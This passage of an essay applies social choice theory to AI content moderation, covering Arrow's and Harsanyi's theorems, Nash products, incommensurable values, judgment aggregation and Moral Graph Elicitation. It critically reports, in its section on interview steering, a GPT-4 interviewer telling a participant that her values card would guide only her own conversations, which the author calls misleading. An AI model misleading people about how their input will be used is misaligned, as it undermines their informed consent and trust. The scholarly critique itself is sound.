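A more technical reply is that people could rank more detailed options. Arrow meant his social states to be complete descriptions of society, so we can replace "leave the post up" with "leave it up, with its targets safe and the debate open" and "leave it up, with its targets driven away". If one person supports free speech only when it helps people find the truth, and another supports it regardless, they will rank some of these detailed options differently, even if they agree about the actual post.

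This reply is strong because, given enough hypothetical comparisons, almost any difference in reasons that would affect a decision should appear somewhere in the rankings. Edelman and colleagues partly concede this when they write that preferences cannot encode justifications "without impractically large state spaces", meaning far too many options to compare.

Suppose ten yes-or-no considerations might matter to the moderator's decision. Each of the three actions can then come with any of 1,024 combinations, which makes 3,072 options and about 4.7 million pairs to compare. With 20 considerations, there are more than three million options and about five trillion pairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a plain list of comparisons would give little or no guidance in a situation that isn't on the list.

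However, nobody needs to ask every question. If the considerations simply add up, a utility function can represent the whole ranking with about 20 weights, which a platform could estimate from a modest number of comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are useful because people usually design them to be compact. So the size of the full list is not a decisive objection.

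Choosing the 20 considerations is the harder problem. Edelman and colleagues argue that it already requires a theory of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to ask about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, and choosing these questions takes some understanding of integrity. A defender of preferences can accept this and still call the result a model of preferences, in which case the two sides disagree more about what to call the model than about what to build.

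Even detailed rankings could show only that a person stops supporting free speech when open debate no longer leads to the truth. They would not include her argument that open debate does lead to the truth, or that truth is worth the harm. So the platform could predict her choices but could not give Group B any reasons that might change their minds.

### Does a decision rule need to know the reasons?

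The most direct reply is that a decision rule is supposed to count views, not explain them. Voters in an election don't have to say why they chose a candidate, and few people think they should. A ballot without reasons gives the same weight to someone who argues well and someone who can't put her view into words. Voters also don't have to convince an official that their reasons are good enough. If the rule took reasons into account, somebody would have to assess them, and that person would gain a good deal of power over the result.

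Mongin's argument is compatible with this reply. He separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate with the people. If voters unanimously elected a president, the election would be legitimate even if some of them had, for strategic reasons, voted for the candidate they liked least. Mongin thinks agreement for conflicting reasons probably poses a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not one serious enough to call it into question. The platform could likewise treat a vote for labels as authority to use them, without claiming that labels are better for everyone.

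This defence works best when people vote on a definite question and the result covers only that question. It leaves open what justification the platform owes the losing side. It also helps less when an AI moderator has to apply the result to posts nobody has ranked. Suppose two users both wanted the original post removed, one because it contained a slur and the other because it humiliated the minority it attacked. The next post comes from a member of that minority who uses the same slur with pride. The first user would probably want it removed, and the second would want it left up. Their rankings of the original post give the moderator no basis for choosing between them.

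Judges face the same difficulty when they apply a law to a case that legislators did not foresee, but they can look at the debates that preceded the law or ask what purpose it served. A reward model has no record of people's purposes. If it has learned to react to the slur, it will remove the second post, even if most people who voted for removal objected to the humiliation.

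## Can opposed values be weighed on a common scale?

A ranking also leaves out how strongly people care, so it can't show whether Groups A and B would accept a warning label as a compromise. Suppose each user instead scored the options from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the 51 members of Group A gave the label 0.4 and the 49 members of Group B gave it 0.9, the label would have the highest total, with 64.5 against 51 for leaving the post up and 49 for removing it. But the platform would need a way to find these scores, and a reason to think that one person's 0.4 means the same as another's.

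### What Harsanyi proved

The standard way to measure strength of preference is to offer people gambles. Suppose a member of Group A compares a guaranteed label with a lottery that leaves the post up with probability *p* and otherwise removes it. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.4, the label has a utility of 0.4 for her, on a scale where removal is 0 and leaving the post up is 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that when someone's preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions, a single utility function represents all of them. She prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

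In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used such utilities to derive a rule for society. His aggregation theorem assumes that every person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Society's utility for an outcome *s* must then have the form

U(s) = w₁u₁(s) + w₂u₂(s) + … + wₙuₙ(s) + a constant

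where uᵢ is person *i*'s utility function and wᵢ is a weight. If society must also prefer anything that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds a condition of impartiality, under which exchanging people's utilities never changes society's ranking, and this makes the weights equal.

The proof uses the condition that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, so society's utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each person the midpoint of their expected utilities for the two, and it must likewise give society the midpoint of its own. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, has this property for every possible mixture.

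Harsanyi's three assumptions don't determine the weights. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that the weights may be chosen arbitrarily. Impartiality doesn't help either unless people's utilities are in comparable units. Suppose everyone gives the label a utility of 0.3. With equal weights, leaving the post up gets 51, removing it 49 and labelling it 30. If we double the utilities of everyone in Group B, removal gets 98 and wins. The doubled utilities describe exactly the same preferences over lotteries, so no choice by Group B's members could show which version is right. Setting everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0 avoids the problem only by assuming that a user who barely cares about the post has as much at stake as a user it attacks.

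*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts the long debates about the theorem's ethical meaning and about distribution. The economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection applies to an even split. With 50 users in each group, leaving the post up, removing it, and tossing a coin to decide all have the same total. Many people would think the coin toss fairer because it gives both groups a chance. But a society that follows expected utility cannot prefer the coin toss, because a lottery can never be better than all of its possible outcomes.

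### Adding utilities or multiplying them

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If *b* is a group's share of the population, the two rules choose the option with the highest

weighted sum = b_A × u_A + b_B × u_B

Nash product = u_A^(b_A) × u_B^(b_B)

Suppose each group gives its favourite option a utility of 100, its least favourite 1, and the label 40.

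| Option | Group A (51%) | Group B (49%) | Weighted sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 100 | 1 | 51.5 | 10.5 |
| Label | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Remove | 1 | 100 | 49.5 | 9.5 |

The post stays up if the groups' scores are added, but gets a label if they are multiplied. Multiplication heavily penalises an option that gives one group almost nothing. The label would win under multiplication even if both groups gave it only 11, meaning they found it nearly as bad as losing.

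Doubling all of Group B's utilities would not change which option has the highest product, because every option's product would grow by the same factor. The Nash product therefore does not require comparable units, but it does depend on where zero is set. If we add 99 to every utility in the table, leaving the post up still has the highest sum, and it now has the highest product too, at about 142 compared with 139 for the label.

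In bargaining theory, zero stands for what each side gets if they reach no agreement. If the platform's users reach no agreement, the post stays up. Relative to that outcome, Group A has nothing to gain from a label, so no bargain is better for both groups than leaving the post alone. Group B would object that this zero gives Group A what it wants before bargaining begins, so choosing the zero can be as contentious as choosing the weights.

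*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) holds that any theory of compromise must compare people's utilities. It defines a compromise between two parties as the policy that maximises the lower of their two scores. A policy's score for a party is the measured size of the set of policies that the party likes no better than that policy. If the moderator's three options count equally, the label scores two-thirds for both groups, while each extreme scores one-third for the group that opposes it. The label therefore wins, but because the scores depend only on the rankings, it would win even if both groups hated it.

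### Which compromise do people prefer?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people favour the sum or the product when the two conflict. They asked American adults to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each with a different benefit for three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. Participants chose the "best compromise".

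In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for all three groups. The first proposal wins if the savings are added (203 versus 153), but the second wins if they are multiplied (132,651 versus 10,201). Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, or both. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 responses to scenarios where adding and multiplying gave different winners.

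With the area chart, 76% of responses were for the proposal with the highest product and 12% for the one with the highest sum, although the chart made the sum easy to see. Without a chart, the figures were 54% and 17%. The remaining 29% were for a proposal that neither rule supports, which suggests that many people found the bare numbers hard to follow. When one proposal had both the highest product and the highest sum, only 42% of responses without a chart were for it, barely more than the one-third expected from guessing, so the evidence from the charts is more convincing. Participants also preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one that scored highest when a penalty for inequality was subtracted from the sum, at every size of penalty where the two proposals differed.

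Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when the two rules agreed in the scenarios described above, GPT-4 reliably chose their shared answer only when given a description of how to calculate the product. It did better on another set with more varied numbers. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models' answers were closer to random. All these models are now several generations old.

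The choice of rule would seldom matter in some existing datasets. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and product gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, or about 1.5%, and in 0.7% of cases about whom a self-driving car should spare. The results differed in 17% of scenarios with randomly generated benefits. The participants' preference for the product is also only indirect evidence about the moderator, because every health proposal helped every group at least a little and the benefits were given as numbers, so participants did not have to quantify equal standing or self-government.

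*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested agreement rules on language models that bargained for groups. A model played three representatives who voted on a single offer, and every group received a fallback payoff if the vote failed. When GPT-4.1 played games of conflict, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped every group.

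Requiring unanimity protected each group but missed many possible agreements. In a further test with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, this happened because proposers rarely offered plans that helped everyone. Representatives approved all 37 such offers and rejected every offer that would have lost their group points. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 in 60 games to 31. A plan picked at random would have helped every group about half the time. Finding a compromise can therefore be harder than recognising one, although searching helps only if some plan is better than the fallback for every group.

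### Values without a common unit

Sums and products both need numbers, and some philosophers deny that the right numbers always exist. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. The philosopher Ruth Chang stresses in *Hard Choices* (2017) that such values can still be compared. In her example, no unit measures what an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement clearly adds more. Two options are incomparable only if no comparison between them holds. The philosopher Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" more strictly, for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

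The main argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. In Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses, a person must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Members of Groups A and B have no such difficulty over the post, since each knows which option she prefers. But consider a user who takes both free speech and equal standing seriously. The argument has four steps:

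1. She judges that leaving the post up is neither better nor worse than removing it.
2. She judges that leaving it up with a link to a reply from the people it attacks would be slightly better than just leaving it up.
3. She does not judge that leaving it up with the link would be better than removing it.
4. If leaving it up and removing it were equally good, anything better than the one would be better than the other. This contradicts the third step, so they are not equally good.

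So none of the usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between the two options. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and one of any two numbers is higher unless they are equal.

Critics reply that the user may not know which option is better. Chang answers with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. You can taste both, find neither tastier, add whipped cream to the pie, and still find neither tastier. Since you are the authority on what tastes better to you, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. This answer is less convincing in the moderator's case, because nobody has the same authority over what is best for a whole platform. Other critics say that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

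In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, we can work back up the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Because the argument resembles the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, critics suspect that it depends on vagueness, but Chang argues that it doesn't.

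The user's difficulty could therefore have any of four sources:

| Source | What is true of the options | Would a small improvement to one settle it? | Would more knowledge settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | They are equally good | Yes | There is nothing to find out |
| Uncertainty | One may be better, but she doesn't know which | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Incomparability | No comparison holds | No | No |
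| Parity | They are comparable, but not better, worse or equal | No | No |

These differences affect what she should do. If she is indifferent, she can toss a coin, and if she is uncertain, she should look for evidence. Chang thinks that no choice between incomparable options can be justified, but that someone who faces options on a par can give herself a reason to stick with one by committing to it. Amartya Sen takes a less demanding view, on which a choice is justified as long as no other option is better.

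### Why forced choices look the same

Suppose a company asks raters to choose between leaving the post up and removing it. Raters with any of these four difficulties might pick either answer about half the time, and the reward model would then give the two answers equal scores. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates the problem with someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. Her choice doesn't show whether she preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by thinking harder. Wang argues that adding an "incommensurable" button would not help much, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or doubt.

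A company could try to run the small-improvement argument as a survey. Suppose half of raters prefer leaving the post up to removing it, and 90% think adding a link to a reply improves the version that stays up. If the raters were indifferent between leaving the post up and removing it, we would expect about 90% to prefer the linked version to removal. If only half do, indifference is a poor explanation. But Groups A and B would produce the same pattern, since nearly everyone could think the link is an improvement without changing their mind about removal. Asking each person several times would show whether raters are torn or firmly divided into two groups, but it would not distinguish parity from incomparability or uncertainty.

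Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that experiments have found incomplete preferences in some people, and they suggest giving options ranges of utility instead of single numbers. If leaving the post up is worth between 40 and 60 and removing it is worth between 45 and 65, the ranges overlap and the system records no preference. If the first range rose by two points, the ranges would still overlap and the system would still record no preference, as the small-improvement argument requires.

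Wang proposes something similar, an ensemble of reward models that each weigh the objectives slightly differently. The system prefers one option to another only if every model ranks it higher. Suppose each option gets points for free speech and for safety: 10 and 2 for leaving the post up, 2 and 10 for removing it, and 8 and 7 for labelling it. If the permitted weights on free speech run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on safety, the models differ on whether leaving the post up ranks above removing it, but all of them rank labelling first. The proposal is untested, and somebody has to decide which weights to permit. If the range is wide enough to reproduce the full rankings of both Group A and Group B, the ensemble will have no preference between any two options that the groups rank in opposite order.

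### Values people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to put a price on a value. Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, but Raz doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Raz thinks refusing to compare the two is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, Chang disputes this kind of argument, in part on the grounds that it makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

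Philosophers have described free speech rights as "sacred" in a similar way, and members of Group B could say the same of equal standing. If a survey asks them how many insults they would accept in exchange for a livelier debate, they may refuse to answer or make up a number.

Expected utility theory requires someone who prefers leaving the post up to labelling it, and labelling it to removing it, to accept some tiny risk of removal for the chance of leaving it up without a label. Someone who gives one value absolute priority over another may refuse any such risk, and Korinek and Balwit (2022) note in *Aligned with Whom?* that a utility function can't represent such preferences. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem that allows for people who give some values absolute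 priority and leave some options unranked. Society's preferences are still calculated as a sum, but each person's contribution is a mathematical object more general than a number, so the total may not rank every pair of options.

Taking refusals at face value also rewards people for being stubborn. In the earlier table, the 100 users' utilities total 5,149 for leaving the post up and 4,951 for removing it. If one member of Group B claimed a utility of 1,000 for removal instead of 100, removal would win. A platform can prevent this by capping everyone's utilities, but it would then be treating everyone as having the same amount at stake, even if one person is in physical danger and another is merely annoyed.

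### Acting only where people agree

People who disagree about many choices may still agree about some, for instance that A is better than both B and C. Korinek and Balwit suggest treating these shared preferences as a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. They call an AI system socially aligned if it never contradicts this ordering. They also count near-universal agreement, so that a few dissenters can't block a ban on discriminating against minorities.

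A partial ordering also avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns complete rankings. For example, the rule that society prefers one option to another exactly when everybody does meets all of Arrow's other conditions, including the ban on dictators. But *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes a result showing that the impossibility returns if every ordering, including society's, must have a best or worst option. A moderator that has to act needs a best option, or at least a way to choose among those that remain.

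Groups A and B disagree about every pair of options, so the ordering is empty and gives the moderator no instructions. Lowering the standard to 90% agreement changes nothing when the split is 51 to 49. If Group A had 90 members, the same standard would make its entire ranking society's ranking. The ordering therefore gives either no guidance or the majority's view, depending on a threshold that somebody must set.

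It can still rule out bad options. For example, both groups might prefer any of the three responses to secretly removing the post and lying to its author about it. The moderator could then reject that option, but would have no basis for choosing among the other three. Korinek and Balwit accept this limit. They say that where society disagrees, it may agree to let the system's operator decide, and that otherwise governance has to settle the conflict.

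Defenders of a common scale can reply that the moderator has to choose anyway, because waiting for agreement leaves the post up. If it follows a fixed rule, that rule makes a trade-off even if nobody has stated it. Wang gives the example of self-driving cars, whose planning software typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune these weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that they express a defensible view of how to distribute risk. It would be better to state such weights openly, so that people can object to them.

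This reply shows that a choice is unavoidable, but not that a correct exchange rate exists. A platform that removes the post after a vote doesn't have to claim that safety outweighs speech by any particular amount. It can also state the consequences without combining them into one number. Researchers who studied the allocation of donated livers simulated hundreds of possible policies and recorded each one's effects on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. They discarded every policy that another policy matched or beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A platform could similarly test several moderation rules on old posts and publish how much lawful speech each rule would remove and how many attacks it would leave in place.

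## Would collecting reasons or values instead of rankings help?

A platform could ask people for their reasons. Suppose it asks three users whether the post will cause harm, whether that kind of harm justifies removal, and whether the moderator should remove the post. All three agree that the moderator should remove a post if and only if it will cause harm and that kind of harm justifies removal.

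| | Will the post cause harm? | Does such harm justify removal? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each user's answers are consistent, yet a majority accepts each reason for removal and a majority rejects removal. The table also shows why Ben and Carla want the post to stay up, which a ranking would leave out. Ben thinks its harm doesn't justify removal, while Carla thinks it won't do any harm.

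Judgment aggregation is the theory of how a group can combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. The majority's judgments on those questions can conflict. In a court of three judges, two may find that a contract was valid and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, even though only one judge finds both and holds the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars had already noticed in courts.

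Asking people for their reasons can make the conflict worse. List and Pettit imagine three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable, but each doubts a different one of these conditions. Every condition therefore gets two votes out of three, yet nobody wants to give up the pay rise.

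### Why a different voting rule doesn't remove the conflict

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee collective judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them if the rule accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments and treats all people and all claims alike. Treating claims alike, which they call systematicity, means that if the same people accept two claims, the group must accept both or neither.

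The three users' answers show why. Two people think the post will cause harm, two think such harm justifies removal, and two think the post should stay up. A rule that treats all people alike and all claims alike must give these three claims the same answer, because each has two supporters. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, because it must accept removal while denying both of the reasons that removal requires. With an even number of people, an equal split over removal is enough to cause a contradiction, because the group must then accept both removing the post and leaving it up, or neither.

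The dilemma can't arise if everyone in Group A gives one set of answers and everyone in Group B gives another, because the larger group then wins on every question and its answers are consistent. More generally, List found that majority voting avoids the dilemma for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yes answers are at one end. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything. Ana, Ben and Carla can't form such a line. The dilemma arises because people who want the same outcome have different reasons for it, and the platform was meant to collect those reasons.

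### Should the group vote on reasons or on the outcome?

Under premise-based voting, the platform counts votes only on the two reasons and uses the results to decide whether to remove the post. It would remove the post, although two of the three users want it left up. Under conclusion-based voting, the platform counts votes only on removal and would leave the post up.

Premise-based voting gives the platform reasons that it can state to the post's author and apply to later posts. If everyone agreed that the next post would cause the same kind of harm, Ana and Carla would want it removed. A platform that had recorded only the two-to-one vote against removing the first post would wrongly expect the group to leave the next one up.

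But the method gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs. If Ben said that the first post was harmless, a majority would then call it harmless and the post would stay up, as he wants. People may also disagree about which claims are the premises. Carla might start from the principle that such harm justifies removal, while a member of Group A might start from a firm belief that lawful posts should stay up and infer that their harm can't justify removal. List and Pettit find no independent way to tell which claims should be the premises.

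A platform could also let one person, probably someone at the company, settle any conflict. Or it could accept a claim only if a large enough majority supports it, which with three questions means more than two-thirds. If three claims each pass that threshold, fewer than a third of people reject each one, so at least one person accepts all three, and the claims must be consistent. In the table no claim has more than two-thirds support, so the group would reach no judgment on any of them and the post would stay up by default.

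### Rankings as a kind of judgment

We can rewrite a ranking as a set of yes-or-no judgments, such as "leaving the post up is better than labelling it". Dietrich and List (2005) use this translation in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* to show that preference aggregation is a special case of judgment aggregation. A majority cycle is then a discursive dilemma, because majorities accept three comparisons that can't all be true.

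Their main theorem applies to sets of claims with enough logical connections between them. For such sets, dictatorships are the only rules that accept every combination of consistent judgments, always return a complete and consistent result, respect unanimity, and decide each claim only by people's views on that claim. Comparisons among three or more options have enough of these connections, so Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows directly.

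So collecting judgments instead of rankings doesn't avoid Arrow's problem in general, though it can in particular cases. For example, the three claims about the post are less closely connected than comparisons among three options, so the platform could accept each claim when every user accepts it and reject it otherwise. This rule would never produce a contradiction or make anyone a dictator, but a single user could block every removal.

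Judgment aggregation can show whether people disagree about facts or about principles, but it shows little about the principles themselves. If Groups A and B gave opposite answers when asked whether such harm justifies removal, the platform would learn nothing more about open argument or equal standing.

### How Moral Graph Elicitation works

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose collecting values in more detail and asking people how those values fit together. They reject voting on values or averaging them, because different values are useful in different situations and people learn better values over time. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, produces a network of values that developers could use to train a language model.

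Each participant starts with a difficult question that someone might put to ChatGPT. In one of the trial's three questions, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. The participant says what ChatGPT should take into account, and a GPT-4 chatbot then interviews them. If the participant begins with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot may ask what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

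The interview uses a definition of values that comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Values are criteria that people use in making choices and that matter to them as more than a means to an end. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it allows the intimacy you care about in friendship is a value, but whether it is open is only a practical requirement.

The chatbot writes the result on a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list distinguishes values that share a name. For example, one person who values honesty may watch for doubts about the evidence behind their claims, while another watches for phrasing a listener could misunderstand. The system merges cards that describe the same value, and 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

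Participants next judge whether one value is wiser than another. A value counts as wiser than an older one in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the older one. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person became wiser.

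For example, another question was about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. GPT-4 compared the values "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". It wrote that both were really about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity could be a stronger source of these than discipline alone. It then turned this reasoning into a story about a parent. If most participants who judge such a story agree that the parent became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from discipline to curiosity and label it with the situation it applies to.

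The result is the moral graph. The researchers use PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to find the winning values for each situation. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. If participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D, even if nobody compared D with B.

### What the trial found

The researchers recruited 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

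Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two group discussions with 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every relevant question about trust in the process and feeling represented. This is encouraging, though people may simply prefer a long conversation about themselves to a list of statements.

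The best-known result is that 89% of participants considered the outcome fair. The researchers showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether theirs had ended up in a fair position. The paper also describes the same 89% as thinking the whole graph was fair and as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. Both claims go further than the question participants answered. Someone can accept that their value lost fairly without thinking the winning value is better, just as a voter can accept an election result.

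Results on the abortion question give some evidence that the graph can reflect relevant experience. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of them (22%). As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank results but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. A single value is weak evidence, and the finding depends on treating personal experience as expertise.

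Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values collected for one question would apply to others. Participants saw cards written for their own question mixed with cards written for other questions, and chose those that would be wise for their own. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards were so general that they fit advice about abortion and advice about homework equally well.

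The trial did not include training a model on the graph. An earlier account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, predicted that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a follow-up project to fine-tune an open model, for which he raised $5,550. Whether the method could work for larger and more diverse populations was still an open question in 2025, according to Edelman and colleagues, who include all three of its inventors.

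### Does voting return one level up?

Moral Graph Elicitation asks people to vote on which values are wiser, rather than for their favourite value. Majorities can form a cycle on these comparisons just as they can on options. The trial produced one small cycle, which the researchers handled by ignoring its arrows. PageRank also makes a value's position depend on votes about other values, so adding a third value could change which of two values ranks higher, a weakness it shares with the Borda count.

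Suppose the method found one value in each group. Group A pays attention to whether people can answer one another and change their minds, and Group B pays attention to whether the people under attack still feel able to take part. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from Group B's value to Group A's. The 51 members of Group A say the person became wiser, and the 49 members of Group B disagree. Under a simple majority rule, the arrow points to Group A's value by 51 to 49, the same margin that would have left the post up in a vote on the options.

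According to the Institute's account, the researchers drew an arrow only if there was little disagreement about its direction. The 51 to 49 split would then produce no arrow. This would record the dispute more accurately, but the moderator would still have to decide what to do with the post, without any guidance.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply that real conflicts between values are rare. They think many apparent conflicts come from slogans, or from values that suit different situations. Where a conflict remains, people may agree on a third value that balances the other two. For example, both groups might agree that it is wiser to ask whether the people under attack can answer on equal terms. The platform might then leave the post up but stop its author's followers from flooding the replies. This would be an advance on rankings, because people voting only on whether to leave the post up,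 label it or remove it could not have arrived at this option.

In the trial, only about 4% of comparisons remained unresolved. In the Institute's earlier count, 71 possible arrows had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. But the questions may have made agreement easier. Participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk to a girl who would then make her own choice about abortion. The Institute says that Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values for this conversation despite their different views about abortion itself. People could agree that ChatGPT should help her think clearly and still disagree about whether abortion should be legal. A moderation policy is more like an abortion law, since it binds people who reject it.

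For conflicts that remain, the researchers suggest leaving the choice to the model's discretion, training separate models, or using another method such as voting. They say their approach is not well suited to questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses. If Groups A and B each still find their own value wiser, the platform must again choose among the methods in the earlier sections.

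### Do the interviewer and the stories steer people?

The researchers published one full interview about the abortion question. The participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about personal experiences, she described once thinking she was pregnant and later changing her mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

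The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her. This was misleading, since the project was meant to find values for a model that everyone would use. She then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The published card doesn't include this restriction.

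In that part of the graph, the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which concerns a person's relationship with their faith and conscience. The researchers present this as evidence that their method resists ideology. But the participant's main claim was that the unborn child has a soul and that killing it is wrong. That claim appears in neither value, and someone who looked only at the graph would not know she had made it.

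Her acceptance of the card is also weak evidence that it expressed her view. Edelman and colleagues warn of a similar problem with unstructured text, where long conversations make it hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they accept because a model suggested it. A more structured format doesn't remove this problem if a language model fills it in. Researchers could test for it by showing participants several cards, including one that keeps their original claim, and asking which they prefer.

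The stories raise a similar worry because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read an argument for one direction before they voted. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to deliberation, in which people hear reasons before they decide, but acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. It would also help to write equally persuasive stories in both directions. If most people said the parent became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and most people in another sample said the same about the reverse, the votes would depend more on the stories than on the values.

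A commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, asked whether the researchers had measured how sensible changes to the process alter the results. The choice of interviewer, the instructions for the stories and the rule for merging cards could each affect which value wins.

### Who decides what counts as a value?

The method depends on separating values from slogans and from means to other ends. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and give "Defund the Police" as an example. This definition might also cover Group A's belief that people should govern themselves through open argument and Group B's belief that platforms must protect people's equal standing. Both are views about how society should work, which is what the groups disagree about.

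The researchers would reply that the interview is meant to find the value behind such a belief. For instance, someone may oppose hierarchies because she values hearing from people with little power.

This reply works if the political belief rests on a personal value. But a member of Group B may think that people have a right not to face attacks on their equality, and that this right holds regardless of what she pays attention to when she makes choices. If the chatbot turns this into a card about noticing when others feel excluded, it replaces a claim about what people owe one another with a description of her sensitivity. Group A might agree that such sensitivity is wise and still deny that anyone has that right.

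Accepting every statement would also cause problems. In an earlier project that used Pol.is to collect principles for an AI system, participants supported statements such as "The AI should be fun", which are of very little use to a moderator. Any method that aims to guide decisions therefore has to filter what people say. The filter in Moral Graph Elicitation is at least public, so people who dislike it can see what it excludes.

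### Combining whole value systems

Other researchers still rank values but also record what each value means to each person. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, define a value system as a set of values and a person's priorities among them. Each value gives every action a score between −1 and 1 in a given context. They argue that ordinary voting rules can combine the priorities but may miss differences in the scores.

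In their example, two people both put security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. Any sensible rule for combining their priorities would put security first. But if the first person scores carrying a gun as 1 for security and the second scores it as −1, the average is 0. The group then couldn't use its most important value to choose a gun policy, although both people think that value decides the question.

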